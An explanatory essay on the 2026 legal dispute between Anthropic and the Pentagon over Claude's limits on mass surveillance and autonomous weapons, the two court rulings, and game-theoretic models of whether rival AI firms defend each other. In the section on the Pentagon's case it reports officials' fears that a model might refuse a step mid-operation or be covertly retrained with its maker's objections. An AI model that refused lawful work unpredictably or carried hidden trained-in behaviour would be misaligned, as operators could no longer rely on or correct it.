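# When competing AI firms defend each other's safety limits against government pressure

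## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that build advanced AI systems set terms on what their customers, including governments, may do with them. A safety limit, often called a "red line" in the industry, is a use of its system that a company refuses to allow. A government that dislikes a limit can buy from another company. It can also press the first company to drop the limit and punish it for refusing. Competitors then have to choose whether to defend that company, keep quiet or take the contracts it loses.

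The best-documented case is a dispute that began in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. The government then formally labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that designation was lawful.

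### The contract and the two limits

The two sides mostly agree on the events up to March 2026. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling in which Judge Rita Lin noted where they differ.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for two years nobody in the government treated those limits as a security problem. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement,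 worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an all-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose without further limits from the supplier. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the clause into every department contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's competitors.

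Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up the last two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it seems to. Resolving that objection would require new legislation. Anthropic also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, an objection that could lapse as models improve. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if the two could not agree.

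### The orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the military. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a hazard and the second treats it as indispensable.

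Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered on social media that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered even work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot supplier using Claude to write its advertisements.

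The paperwork for the supply chain risk designation came afterwards. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it excludes the supplier's products from covered government systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, justified the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all department systems within 180 days.

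OpenAI, Anthropic's best-known rival, announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the 27 February orders. Technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court by filing amicus briefs (written arguments from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit). Employees of OpenAI and Google also did so, in a personal capacity.

### Why there were two lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two statutes and each leads to a different court.

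The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or for commanding forces. It defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions that nobody wanted, or "otherwise subvert" it. Before acting, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. Anthropic challenged the designation under this law, along with the two social media orders, in the federal district court in San Francisco, where the case went to Lin.

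The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers acts that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. When the case began, Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company notified of an exclusion under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear the challenge. The D.C. Circuit's decision came to depend on the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate".

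### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from the premise that elected officials and the law decide what the military may do. On this view, a supplier that adds its own prohibitions has acquired what Hegseth called "veto power" over operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed an amicus brief on the government's side, made a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor of mission-critical AI that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the department should not have to bear. Even Amodei conceded part of the argument in his statement of 26 February, which accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

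Another fear is that a model could fail in the field, since nobody can fully predict what a large language model will do. A commander might build a plan around one, only for it to refuse a step halfway through the operation because its maker trained it to refuse such steps. Other units would already be moving, and there would be no time to switch models. This was a practical concern in the spring of 2026, when the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran, as Fox News reported.

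Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Claude's refusal in 2025 of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. He concluded from these incidents that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, which might disable the model or change its behaviour if it felt that someone had crossed its limits.

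During the litigation, the government came to accept that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the company could not switch Claude off during a battle. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might quietly train its objections into the next version before delivering it. They added that ending the contract would not remove the danger, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell to the military.

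That later claim is the better one. Testing before delivery cannot cover every situation, and Anthropic had told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company with convictions like that has more reason than an indifferent one to build them into its product. But the two limits that set off the dispute were purely contractual, which weakens the argument. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department did with Claude, and a contract term cannot make a model stop working. The refusals at the health agency came from the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The Pentagon feared a trained refusal, and an all-lawful-use clause does not rule that out for any supplier.

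### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked the government's measures while the case continued. She wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quoted that line and reported that Michael called the decision "a disgrace". On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly everything.

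Lin's main ground was retaliation. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the second point. As evidence of motive, Lin had posts in which Trump and Hegseth wrote of arrogance, ideology and a "radical left" company. She also had Michael's memo, in which he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons a manageable negotiation had become a security threat.

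The government replied that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had been in force for two years while officials praised the product, and no one had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also cited the government's brief, which argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Accepting the clause on 27 February would not have removed that danger, so Lin concluded that, by the government's logic, Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by giving in.

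In this part of the ruling, Lin wrote that a public example works by deterring third parties, in this case presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors".

She also found that the government had violated due process by giving a domestic company a damaging label and taking away its right to compete for federal work without warning it or letting it respond. A chance to respond would have mattered because Michael's central fear rested on a technical misunderstanding that Anthropic could have corrected.

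She held that Congress aimed the 2010 statute at covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier who argues openly over contract terms is doing neither. The department had also skipped required steps. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the department's negotiator, although department rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. She suspected a pretext because Michael's memo appeared one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion, and Michael sent his "very close" email two days after the memo. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic at all.

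Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she excluded several agencies from her ruling because they had taken no final action. Most importantly, she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, so it can still drop Claude over the two limits if it uses ordinary procurement. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was expected to appeal.

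### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Anthropic lost an early ruling in the Washington case on 8 April, when Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply in wartime. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes them on the "novel and difficult questions" in the case, including what counts as a supply chain risk and when a matter is urgent enough for shortened procedures.

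At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable the technology is. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined.

The majority relied chiefly on the wording of the 2018 act. Anthropic had argued that the act concerns hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. The fullest published analysis of the majority's response is *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic and dislikes the result. The analysis reports that the majority examined the verbs in the definition and found no requirement of bad motive or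 secrecy. To "manipulate" something means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" means only to decline to allow. On that reading, what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

With motive excluded from the definition, the remaining question was largely how far judges should defer to the department. The majority held that judges owe it more latitude on national security assessments, and that it had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling it a "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

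Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Using the same methods of interpretation and the history of the act, she concluded that Congress had legislated against "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company that writes its restrictions into a contract and defends them in public deceives nobody. She also argued that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable poses a certainty of manipulation rather than a risk.

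Her point also applies to other AI companies. If intent is irrelevant, any company that keeps a safety limit in a Pentagon contract could receive the same designation once the department decides the limit is unreasonable. Anthropic's rivals have learned that, at least for now, good faith and a clean security record are no defence under the 2018 act.

The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they interpret different statutes with different definitions. Lin also had more to consider, including two sweeping public orders that the government barely tried to defend, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a procurement decision. Their findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. Both courts examined the same dispute over the same few weeks, but Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had made a reasonable judgment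 about risk. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because of the evidence in her order, particularly the sequence of dates and the "very close" email. She was not asked to interpret the 2018 act, however, and this evidence does not show that she would have done so correctly.

### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the panel or the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the majority has given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even where there is no evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Some outside lawyers agree with Anthropic on the statute. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking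 for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the panel had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. The prediction rests on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

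Since a presidential memo in June, suppliers have needed the government's permission to switch off, weaken or alter any model that troops rely on. This addresses much of the fear that a supplier could disrupt military operations, whether or not that supplier sets safety limits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, also reported that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. A win before the full court could restore Anthropic's right to compete for Pentagon contracts, but it would not oblige the department to bring any of that work back.

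## What each rival gains and loses by defending a competitor

Other AI companies can win the classified work that the Pentagon has moved off Anthropic's models. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling would let the Pentagon designate those companies too, so a rival that files an amicus brief for Anthropic is protecting itself while helping a competitor back into the market.

### One company's decision

A simple rule puts both effects on one scale. It is an illustration invented for this case, with made-up numbers, and does not come from the research literature. A company defends its competitor if

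d(b − g) > c

Here d is how much the company's support raises the chance that the punishment fails, and b is the value to the company of avoiding the same punishment. The variable g is the business it gains if its competitor stays excluded, and c is what it loses by angering the government.

The company gets b if the punishment fails and g if it stands. Speaking up raises the probability that the punishment fails by d, which is worth d(b − g) on average, and costs c whatever the court decides.

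Suppose a company's support raises the chance of success by ten percentage points (d = 0.1), safety from the same punishment is worth 100, and the harm from angering the government is 3. If the company stands to gain 40 from its competitor's exclusion, defending the competitor is worth 0.1 × (100 − 40) = 6. That is more than 3, so the company speaks up. If it stands to gain 80, defending is worth only 0.1 × (100 − 80) = 2, so it stays silent. The break-even point is a gain of 70. If the gain exceeds 100, the company would want the punishment to stand even if speaking up did not anger the government.

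The company bears c for certain, while b counts only in proportion to d. With d = 0.1, b must rise by 10 to offset a rise of 1 in c. This ratio matters because a public punishment raises b by giving rivals more to fear for themselves, and raises c by making them more nervous about objecting. The deterrent that Lin described probably works best on companies that doubt their support would change anything. Outside support matters most when the outcome is uncertain, as it was in Anthropic's two cases.

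The figure for g should include only business that depends on the competitor staying excluded, so it may be smaller than it first appears. A rival that already has some of the Pentagon's classified work could keep much of it even if Anthropic won in court, so it would probably give up less by supporting Anthropic now than it would have in March.

The rule also leaves out customer goodwill. In the example with g = 80, the company falls only 1 short of defending its competitor, so a little goodwill would change its decision. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Claude topping the App Store as OpenAI accepted its Pentagon deal. But those customers were rewarding the company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, and it is less clear that they would reward a rival for filing a brief on that company's behalf.

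### Free riding

A company that passes this test may still hope to free ride, benefiting from a common defence while leaving others to mount it. If a court rules that the government cannot punish suppliers over their safety limits, every AI company is protected, including those that kept quiet.

The economist Mancur Olson analysed the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes as the first book-length study of it. He argued that people with a common interest may not act on it, though economists had often assumed they would. Olson's later summary, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who pays no dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff still gets the higher price, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide whether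 the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore does not pay, and if all the farmers reason this way, there is no lobby.

Small groups have an advantage in securing shared benefits. In an industry with two equal firms, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be enough to justify lobbying alone. Each firm's choices also visibly affect the other, which gives them a reason to bargain. With ten equal firms, each gets a tenth of the benefit, and with a million, almost no incentive remains. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so on Olson's account they are much better placed than farmers to defend each other. By the same argument, they are also better placed to fix prices.

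Members with large stakes also act more readily. A member will pay for the whole defence if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. Suppose a lawsuit costs 30 and winning it is worth a total of 100 to five companies. If each gains 20, none of them will pay for it alone. If one gains 60 and the others gain 10 each, the first will pay even if the other four contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", where "great" refers to a member's interest in the result. Anthropic had by far the greatest interest in this case, and it brought both lawsuits.

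Olson's lobbying examples don't fully fit AI companies, because defending Anthropic combines two situations he treated separately. Firms that lobby for a tariff or a tax cut welcome every ally, since one firm's tax cut takes nothing from another's, but when they sell their products they want as few competitors as possible. AI companies can all share the legal protection won by defending Anthropic, but only one of them can win a given contract. If the contract is valuable enough, a rival has reason to stay silent even when its support would decide the case.

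Groups can overcome free riding with selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Unions have picket lines, and professional associations offer insurance and certification. A technology trade association can similarly fund a brief from dues that companies pay for other reasons. That also lowers c, since no single company has to put its name on the brief.

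Pride can keep a firm from joining a common defence even when joining would benefit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they resent carrying those who do not. Executives who have spent years competing with Anthropic may react the same way.

Oliver (2014) disputed the view that large groups do worse. A large university is more likely to have the minimum number of willing students that a demonstration needs, and larger groups also have more resources. For AI, this suggests looking beyond the few companies that build competing models to the chip makers, cloud providers and defence contractors around them. Many of these also sell to the government and could face the same treatment, but they gain little or nothing from Anthropic's exclusion (g is near zero). The rule therefore predicts that they will speak up sooner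 than Anthropic's direct rivals.

### When one defender is enough

One well-argued brief may give a court everything that five would. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure. If at least one player volunteers, every player gets a benefit b; otherwise nobody does. Each volunteer loses a smaller amount c. A player should therefore volunteer only if nobody else will.

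The game has a stable outcome for each player, in which that player volunteers and the rest do nothing. But Diekmann (1993) noted that players usually cannot reach one of these without coordinating. If they cannot agree on who goes first, each may act with some probability, set so that acting and staying silent are equally good. Acting gives b − c for certain. Staying silent gives b unless all N − 1 other players are silent too. If each stays silent with probability q, the two choices are equal when

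b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that all N players stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If a company loses a third as much by defending a competitor as it gains from the defence, then with two companies each acts 67% of the time, and the chance that neither acts is 11%. With five companies, each acts 24% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 25%. Adding potential defenders makes a defence less likely, because each one relies more on the others.

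Diekmann's players gain nothing when nobody acts, but an AI company might gain its competitor's business. We can account for this gain, g, by replacing b with b − g in the formula. With five companies and the earlier figures of b = 100 and c = 3, raising g from 40 to 80 raises the chance that nobody acts from about 2% to 9%. These chances are low because the model assumes that a single volunteer is sure to succeed, but no legal brief is sure to succeed.

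Real groups often do better than the formula suggests. *Let George Do It* notes that large groups that have overcome the problem are easy to find. The formula also assumes identical players, but the company being punished has the most at stake and is the obvious one to act first. Once it has sued, its rivals are deciding whether to add their support, which is worth less than the first company's challenge.

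The players in Diekmann's game also choose without seeing what the others do, whereas companies can watch each other's court filings and public statements. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that when players can observe each other, they have to decide how long to wait. Each hopes another will volunteer first, but the delay leaves them all worse off. Anthropic's rivals had little time to wait at the start, because Lin's preliminary injunction came only 17 days after Anthropic filed its lawsuits.

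### When three of five must act

One company's refusal of an all-lawful-use clause achieves little if the government can buy a similar system elsewhere. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* treats the general case, in which a public good needs a certain number of contributors. Suppose there are five companies and the government will back down only if at least three resist. Success is worth 30 to each of the five, and resisting costs 10. Each company then faces these results:

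| Other companies resisting | Result if it resists | Result if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | −10 | 0 |
| Two | 20 | 0 |
| Three or four | 20 | 30 |

This is a coordination game, in which each company wants to resist only if enough others do. The outcome is stable only if nobody resists or exactly three companies do. If nobody resists, a company that started alone would lose 10 and achieve nothing. If three resist, any of them that stopped would save 10 but lose 30, and a fourth that joined would lose 10 and gain nothing. With one or two resisters, each would rather stop because their resistance fails. With four or five, any one of them could stop and save 10, and the resistance would still succeed.

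In Diekmann's game, where one brief is enough, the companies cannot all stay silent indefinitely, because any of them would rather act alone than see the defence fail. When the defence needs three companies, all five can stay silent indefinitely, even though they would all be better off if they all resisted. News that a rival is filing lets the others stay silent if one brief is enough, but if three companies are needed, news that two have committed brings in the third.

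Even companies that want to resist have to settle which three will do it. There are ten possible trios, and every company would prefer to be one of the two left out. If they cannot talk, each has to estimate the chance that exactly two of the other four will resist, and at these costs resisting is worthwhile only if that chance is above one in three. If a company thinks that each of the others will resist independently with the same probability, that probability has to be between about 38% and 62%, because resisting is probably futile below that range and the others can probably manage without help above it.

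Companies don't have to guess each other's intentions if those intentions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that the others know them, and so on. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation between AI developers.

The weakest assumption in this game is that everyone knows how many refusals would make the Pentagon back down. Nobody can be sure of that number. If the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier, all five companies must refuse, and any one of them can end the resistance by signing. Joint refusal is then stable only if the contract is worth less than the 20 that each company gets by holding out, but the government can raise its offer to selected companies.

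### When the companies expect to deal with each other again

A company that takes a competitor's contracts this year may need that competitor's support next year. Game theorists study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two companies can support each other's safety limits or defect, which here means accepting terms that the other company refused, even though both would be better off if both refused. The payoff notation below follows the survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016). If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, it gets the temptation payoff, T, and the other gets S, the worst result.

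Suppose that each company cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. Continued cooperation pays R in every round. Defecting pays T once and P from then on. If δ is the discount factor, the weight that a company gives to the next round relative to the current one, cooperation pays at least as well when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The course slides *Discounted Repeated Games* by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work through a game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate (R) and 1 if both defect (P), while a player who defects alone gets 5 (T). With these payoffs, cooperation lasts only if each company cares about the next round at least 0.5 times as much as about this one. If T rises to 9, that threshold rises to 0.75.

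The discount factor includes the chance that there will be a next round. A patient company might value next year's profits at 95% of this year's but think there is only a 70% chance that it will ever need its competitor's support. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. It will cooperate when the temptation is 5 and defect when it is 9.

S does not appear in the condition, but it affects whether steady cooperation is the best the two companies can do. As Dal Bó and Fréchette explain, theorists often require 2R to exceed T + S, since otherwise the companies could do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With R = 3 and T = 9, S must be below −3, so a company that cooperates alone must suffer a real loss. A supply chain risk designation could easily cause such a loss.

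Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible, but people often fail to cooperate even then. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from experiments in which 2,415 participants each played several repeated games. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increased opening-round cooperation only from 49% to 62% in people's first game. By their fifteenth game, the same change increased it from 20% to 81%, which suggests that people learned to take future rounds into account. AI companies have hardly any experience of defending one another, so they may behave more like the beginners.

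The repeated game also assumes that each company can tell whether the other has cooperated. Askell and colleagues, who studied whether competing developers would keep investing in safety, pointed out that cooperation comes in degrees and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept its word. A rival that signs a Pentagon contract with some limits still in it could have defected or won a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic and the rival might disagree about which. Askell and colleagues also warned that very rapid progress in AI could make the situation more like a game played once, with no later round to worry about.

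Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the other side will cooperate. The other four are changes in payoffs: a higher payoff when both cooperate (R), a higher payoff for cooperating alone (S), a lower payoff for defecting alone (T) and a lower payoff when both defect (P). The government directly controls two of these payoffs. It lowers S when it punishes a company that keeps its limits, and it raises T when it offers a larger contract to a company that drops them.

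## How a government can split a group of suppliers

In the games between rival companies, the government's rewards and punishments were fixed in advance. A real government chooses them, and it can punish one supplier while rewarding another. It can also approach suppliers in any order and control much of what each one knows about the others. A divide-and-conquer offer gives some members of a group better terms than others so that the members stop refusing together. In many models of such offers, the buyer gives up far less to split the group than the group loses.

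### A ruler who shares the gains

The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that officials respect limits on their power, including citizens' rights, only when doing so is in their own interest, which requires citizens to be ready to resist together. A ruler can avoid joint resistance by wronging one group and sharing the proceeds with another.

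Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assigned payoffs to this game and had people play it. The ruler takes 6 from one citizen. Of that, 3 is destroyed, 1 goes to a second citizen, and the ruler keeps 2. The seizure fails only if both citizens challenge it, and challenging it lowers a citizen's payoff whether or not it works. If the ruler robs both citizens, each wants to resist as long as the other does. If the ruler robs only one, the other would lose by joining a challenge, because success would also take away the 1 they gained. The victim knows this and doesn't resist alone, so the seizure succeeds and the two citizens together lose 5.

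A supply chain risk designation has a similar structure if the designated company's competitors then get its contracts. The company loses a lot, its rivals pick up part of the business, and some of what it loses benefits nobody, whether or not officials planned it that way.

In Weingast's model, citizens also have to agree on what counts as a violation, and he thought a constitution could help by giving them a common standard. AI companies have no agreed list of limits, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether designating Anthropic was lawful. A rival that wants to keep its contracts can reasonably say it doesn't know whether the government has done anything wrong.

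Repeated dealings should encourage companies to defend each other, since the company that benefits today could be the victim next time. But the ruler also remembers who resisted, and Cason and Mui pointed out that a ruler can threaten to make any beneficiary who objects the next victim. This may keep even a sympathetic beneficiary quiet. In their experiments, repetition made divide-and-conquer less common than in a one-off game, but leaders still chose it at least half the time, and they targeted beneficiaries who had resisted earlier. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels every round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often. A trade association's amicus brief similarly makes it a little harder to tell which members resisted.

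It also helped to let the two citizens privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, as some versions of the experiment did, even though the messages were not binding. If everyone were selfish, such messages would be useless in a one-off game, because the beneficiary would always go along with the ruler. But some people dislike the seizure enough to give up money to stop it, and the messages helped victims find them. The beneficiary's message mattered most. Repeating the game without messages did no better than allowing messages in a one-off game.

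For AI companies, the equivalent is a statement from the rival that stands to gain the contract, since everyone already knows the punished company objects. The experiment probably overstates how much such statements would achieve, because its participants were playing for small sums and a company's board may be less willing to give up a large contract on principle.

### Why merchants' boycotts failed

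Medieval merchants who traded abroad risked having a local ruler seize their goods. They could threaten to trade elsewhere, but that threat was weak until they formed guilds. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a repeated game to show why.

Suppose a port already attracts about as many foreign merchants as it can usefully serve. Cheating one of them costs the ruler almost nothing in future revenue, so a boycott by the victim is no deterrent, and a boycott by the victim's friends may not be one either. A boycott by everyone would hurt the ruler, but as merchants leave, the few who remain become more valuable, and the ruler can offer them excellent terms. Each merchant would then do best by trading while the others stay away. The ruler expects this, so the threat of a general boycott does not deter cheating.

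A guild could make the threat of an embargo credible by punishing merchants who kept trading. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, placed an embargo on Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to divide the towns by offering trading privileges to individual ones. Kampen, which was outside the League, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges came to terms with the League in 1360.

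Economists disagree about how much of this depended on punishment. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) presents a later model in which guilds had to be able to restrict membership but did not need to force members to observe an embargo. In both accounts, merchants needed an organisation with some power over who traded.

Greif and colleagues argued that the guilds also benefited rulers, who could make a believable promise of safety and so attract more trade to their cities. The Pentagon may have a similar interest in limiting its own power to punish, because a company considering military work will want to know whether an argument over contract terms could end in a designation.

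### Buying three suppliers for little more than the price of one

The merchants' problem appears in a starker form when a single defector is enough. Suppose three suppliers share a safety limit, and each would lose 10 if it collapsed. One acceptance is enough to collapse it, because the government can then get everything it wants from the company that accepted. Each supplier faces these results:

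| Its choice | If both others refuse | If another supplier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −10 |
| Accept a payment of 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept a payment of 1 | −9 | −9 |

The government publicly offers 11 to the first supplier and 1 to each of the other two. The first does better by accepting, whatever the others do. The other two can see that, so they expect to lose 10 whether or not they accept, and they are better off taking the 1. The government spends 13 to impose a combined loss of 30 on the suppliers. It can lower each offer until it spends barely more than 10 in total, which leaves the first supplier about even and each of the other two nearly 10 worse off.

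If the three suppliers could bargain as one, they would want at least 30 to remove the limit. When removal is worth only 15 to the government, splitting the suppliers lets it get the limit removed even though they lose twice what it gains. When removal is worth 50, the government would be willing to pay the full 30, and splitting the suppliers only changes who bears the loss. Officials who think a safety limit could make a model fail in combat would say the second case is the realistic one.

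Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analysed the general case in which one party makes offers to several others. The buyer only has to leave each supplier as well off as it would be if it refused, so it can pay less when other suppliers' acceptances make refusing worse. It then tends to sign more contracts than would be best for everyone involved. Segal's examples include "yellow dog" contracts, in which individual workers agreed not to join a union that would have strengthened all of them.

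Segal assumed that when several outcomes are stable, the suppliers settle on the one the buyer prefers. On that assumption, the government can offer each supplier 1 instead of offering any of them 11, and all three will accept if each believes that another will. But it is also stable for all three to refuse 1, since a supplier that accepted alone would end up with −9. Offering the first supplier 11 removes the risk that they all refuse.

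The government should also consider which supplier to pay. According to *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025), a buyer facing a group with a shared benefit should start with the member that values the benefit least. If the three suppliers would lose 4, 10 and 16, their total loss is still 30, but the government needs to pay the first supplier only slightly more than 4 to end the limit for all three.

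The government may be able to break the limit for even less money by approaching the suppliers one at a time. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, studied a firm that tries to keep out a competitor by signing customers to exclusive contracts. When the customers are similar and the firm has enough to gain, it can sign them all without paying any of them. The same reasoning applies to the three-supplier example, starting with the last supplier. If the first two refused, the government would pay the third just over 10, and the limit would collapse. The second supplier can foresee this, so it accepts an offer of almost nothing. The first can foresee it too and does the same. As long as the suppliers believe the government would pay the 10, it never has to.

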